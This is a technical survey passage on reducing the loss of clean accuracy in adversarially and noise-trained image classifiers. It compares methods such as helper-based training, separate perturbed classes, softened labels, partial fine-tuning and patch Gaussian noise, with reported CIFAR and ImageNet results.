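Adversarial training can push the boundary farther from an image than the perturbation budget requires. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that the margin grows needlessly along certain adversarial directions, and they attributed part of the lost accuracy to this growth.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is meant to reduce the cost by adding a third term to the TRADES objective. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the TRADES objective in full. HAT works in three steps.

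1. Find the adversarial perturbation of the image, as in TRADES.
2. Double it. The result is the helper example.
3. Train the network to give the helper the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to the singly perturbed image.

Suppose the perturbation moves a picture of a cat by 0.5 and the ordinary network then classifies it as a dog. The network in training must classify the picture as a cat at a distance of 0.5 and as a dog at a distance of 1, so its boundary has to fall between the two. Without the helper, nothing in the loss keeps the boundary from moving beyond 1. If the perturbation doesn't fool the ordinary network, the helper gets the correct label and doesn't limit how far the boundary moves.

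HAT has mixed results. On SVHN, it improved on TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) lists HAT at 92.1% clean and 52.1% robust accuracy, against 90.4% and 49.5% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy, against 56.6% and 25.0% for PGD training, so HAT had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. The HAT figures in this second comparison come from an earlier publication whose training settings may differ.

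*Robust Alignment* applies a related idea to images close to the boundary, meaning those that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can flip. Shrinking the training perturbations for these images to that size, or to zero, improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Doing the same for all the other images removed much of the robustness. This fits the analysis of Ding and colleagues, in which training at a budget larger than an image's margin can shrink that margin.

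The full method also includes a consistency term. It takes two differently cropped or flipped versions of an image, perturbs both and blends them, then trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the unperturbed versions. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 83.7% clean and 47.9% robust accuracy, against 82.9% and 46.7% for PGD training. The gain is small, and an older consistency method, Cons-AT, had already reached 83.4% and 47.7%. On a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy did not change and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. A variant built on MART's loss had 3.2 points lower clean accuracy than PGD training, so it only traded clean accuracy for robustness.

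*Robust Alignment* attributes the gains to a less complicated boundary, assuming that adversarial training makes boundaries more complex than ordinary training does. The paper does not measure the boundary, and curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that adversarial training has the opposite effect.

Smaller budgets for selected images don't always help. In *PUMA* (2024), which trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, adjusting the budget for each image raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, because the average attack during training became weaker.

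### Separate classes for perturbed images

Levi and Kontorovich train the network to put an image and its perturbed copy in different classes instead of the same one. Their CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs, ten for clean images and ten for perturbed ones. They perturb each training image with an attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, and they label a perturbed cat "perturbed cat". At prediction time, each original class receives the higher of its two probabilities.

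Clean images thus keep their own class, and the boundary around them hardly needs to change. In plots of two round clusters with a very large perturbation budget, Levi and Kontorovich judged by eye that the boundaries were much smoother than those from standard adversarial training. For real-world data, they also measured how far random examples lie from the boundary, but distance alone doesn't show how simple the boundary's shape is.

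They also argue statistically that the number of examples a learner needs grows with the complexity of each class region, but only with the logarithm of the number of classes. If every region is a union of two regions half as complex, splitting it into two classes therefore greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The argument assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbations before seeing the data, which a real attacker doesn't have to do.

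On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, the method reached 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 95.4% for ordinary training and 85.1% for standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy matched that of standard adversarial training under PGD (54.6% against 54.5%) but was lower under AutoAttack (40.1% against 51.5%).

The result also depends on what the attacker knows about how the network merges its 20 outputs:

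| Attacker's knowledge | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The weights, but not the merging | 50.3 |
| The weights, and that some merging takes place | 47.8 |
| The weights and the exact merging rule | 40.1 |

Only the last figure is a fair comparison, since a defence shouldn't depend on a secret. Levi and Kontorovich suggest that AutoAttack does more damage than PGD because PGD generated the perturbed classes. If so, the network partly learns to recognize traces of PGD.

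Raising the weight on the perturbed classes from 0.1 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 96.8% to 92.6% and raised robust accuracy from 18.4% to 45.9%, which is still below standard adversarial training. The method therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, but it reaches a range that TRADES could not, because TRADES lost almost all its robustness before its clean accuracy got near 95%. Two standard additions, weight averaging and masking out a patch of each image, together account for part of the gain, 2.2 points of clean and 3.6 points of robust accuracy.

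### More data and softer labels

More images are the most direct remedy for the accuracy loss on photographs, since a shortage of data is its best-supported explanation. The extra images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels them, and a new network then trains adversarially on the original and extra images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so a wrong label from the first network affects only the clean term.

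In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had 84.8% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.7% and 54.1% for TRADES on the original images alone. The extra images therefore raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9. With tens of millions of generated images, clean accuracy rises too, as it did for the CIFAR-100 networks in the earlier section on cost. More images also give the network examples in places where it previously had none, so it can learn where the boundary should run there.

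Removing some training images can improve the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. *PUMA* reports higher clean accuracy at the same robustness after removing images according to their margin. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest images, they gained robustness but lost clean accuracy.

Hard images are a problem because an adversarially trained network memorizes them. Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and one without them. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of those images correctly and the second about 0%, so what a network learns from the rest of the data evidently doesn't carry over to them. During training, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise.

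Lee and colleagues' remedy is to keep the hard images but soften their labels. For the first 90 epochs, they count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image. After that, the easiest image keeps a label of 100% for its class, the hardest gets a lower value, and the others fall in between in proportion to their difficulty. If the hardest image gets 70%, an image half as hard gets 85%. The other nine classes share the remainder equally. Bending the boundary around a few hard images then lowers the training loss by less, although they did not measure the boundary.

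| Data and training | Clean (%), before and after | Robust (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.2 → 87.1 | 51.8 → 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.7 → 85.4 | 54.1 → 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 62.9 → 63.0 | 27.4 → 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.8 → 63.3 | 28.1 → 29.7 |

Here the trade-off itself improves, most clearly for TRADES on CIFAR-100, where both clean and robust accuracy rise. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it matters which images get the softer labels. On SVHN, PGD training with softened labels gained 23.7 points of robust accuracy under a PGD attack but only 6.8 under Adaptive Auto Attack, which shows that weak attacks can overstate the gain.

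Another remedy for memorization is to average a network's weights over part of training and also train it on another network's predictions. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, this combination raised clean accuracy from 87.2% to 88.3% and robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.5%.

### Changing only part of the network

Wang and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and let adversarial training change only about 5% of its weights. To choose them, they run one epoch of adversarial training, record the size of each weight's gradient, and keep the weights with the largest gradients trainable. In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 68% of the total gradient. Freezing the rest should preserve what the network has already learned about clean images.

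Changing only some of the weights during adversarial training mostly doesn't preserve clean accuracy. A ViT-B trained this way had 82.6% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, against 85.0% and 41.2% when all the weights could change. With TRADES, the restriction raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points. Both clean and robust accuracy were lower with the restriction for the smaller ViT-S, for Swin-B, and for ViT-B on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

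The method's advantage is that it needs about 15% less memory than full adversarial training and beats LoRA, a common low-memory method that had only 79.5% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy on the same task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

### Noise on part of the image

The simplest way to reduce the accuracy loss from noise injection is to use less noise. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) drew a new noise level for each training image, uniformly between zero and a maximum. For a ResNet-200 on ImageNet, a maximum of 0.1 left clean accuracy at 78.7%, against 78.6% without noise, and cut the error on corrupted images by about 10%. Doubling the maximum reduced clean accuracy to 78.1% and barely lowered the corruption error further.

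Smaller networks lose accuracy even with weak noise. Lopes and colleagues therefore add noise only to a square patch at a random position in the image. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 × 32 pixels, the patch is 25 pixels wide but can extend past the edge, so it covers about 40% of the image on average. The noise inside it can be ten times as strong as the noise they use on whole images.

Corruption error in the table is relative to ordinary training, and lower is better.

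| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 corruption error | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 1.00 | 76.4 | 1.00 |
| Noise on the whole image | 94.1 | 0.89 | 75.6 | 0.90 |
| Noise on a patch | 96.6 | 0.80 | 76.0 | 0.87 |

The networks are a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Patch noise removes the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, halves it on ImageNet, and reduces errors on corrupted images in both cases. The 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 amounts to 40 test images. Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and noise level partly by clean test accuracy, which slightly favors their method.

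The likely reason is that noise over the whole image obscures fine detail, so the network learns to ignore that detail even where it would help identify the object. Patch noise leaves fine detail intact in the rest of the image. When Lopes and colleagues tested networks on images containing only fine detail, those trained with patch noise did as well as ordinary ones, while those trained with noise on the whole image did much worse.

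Lopes and colleagues tested these networks on noise, blur, weather and compression, but not on adversarial attacks. An adversarially trained network in their comparison had 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a corruption error of 1.05, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Patch noise therefore remedies the accuracy loss from noise injection when the goal is robustness to corruption, but its effect on robustness to attacks and on the shape of the boundary is unknown.
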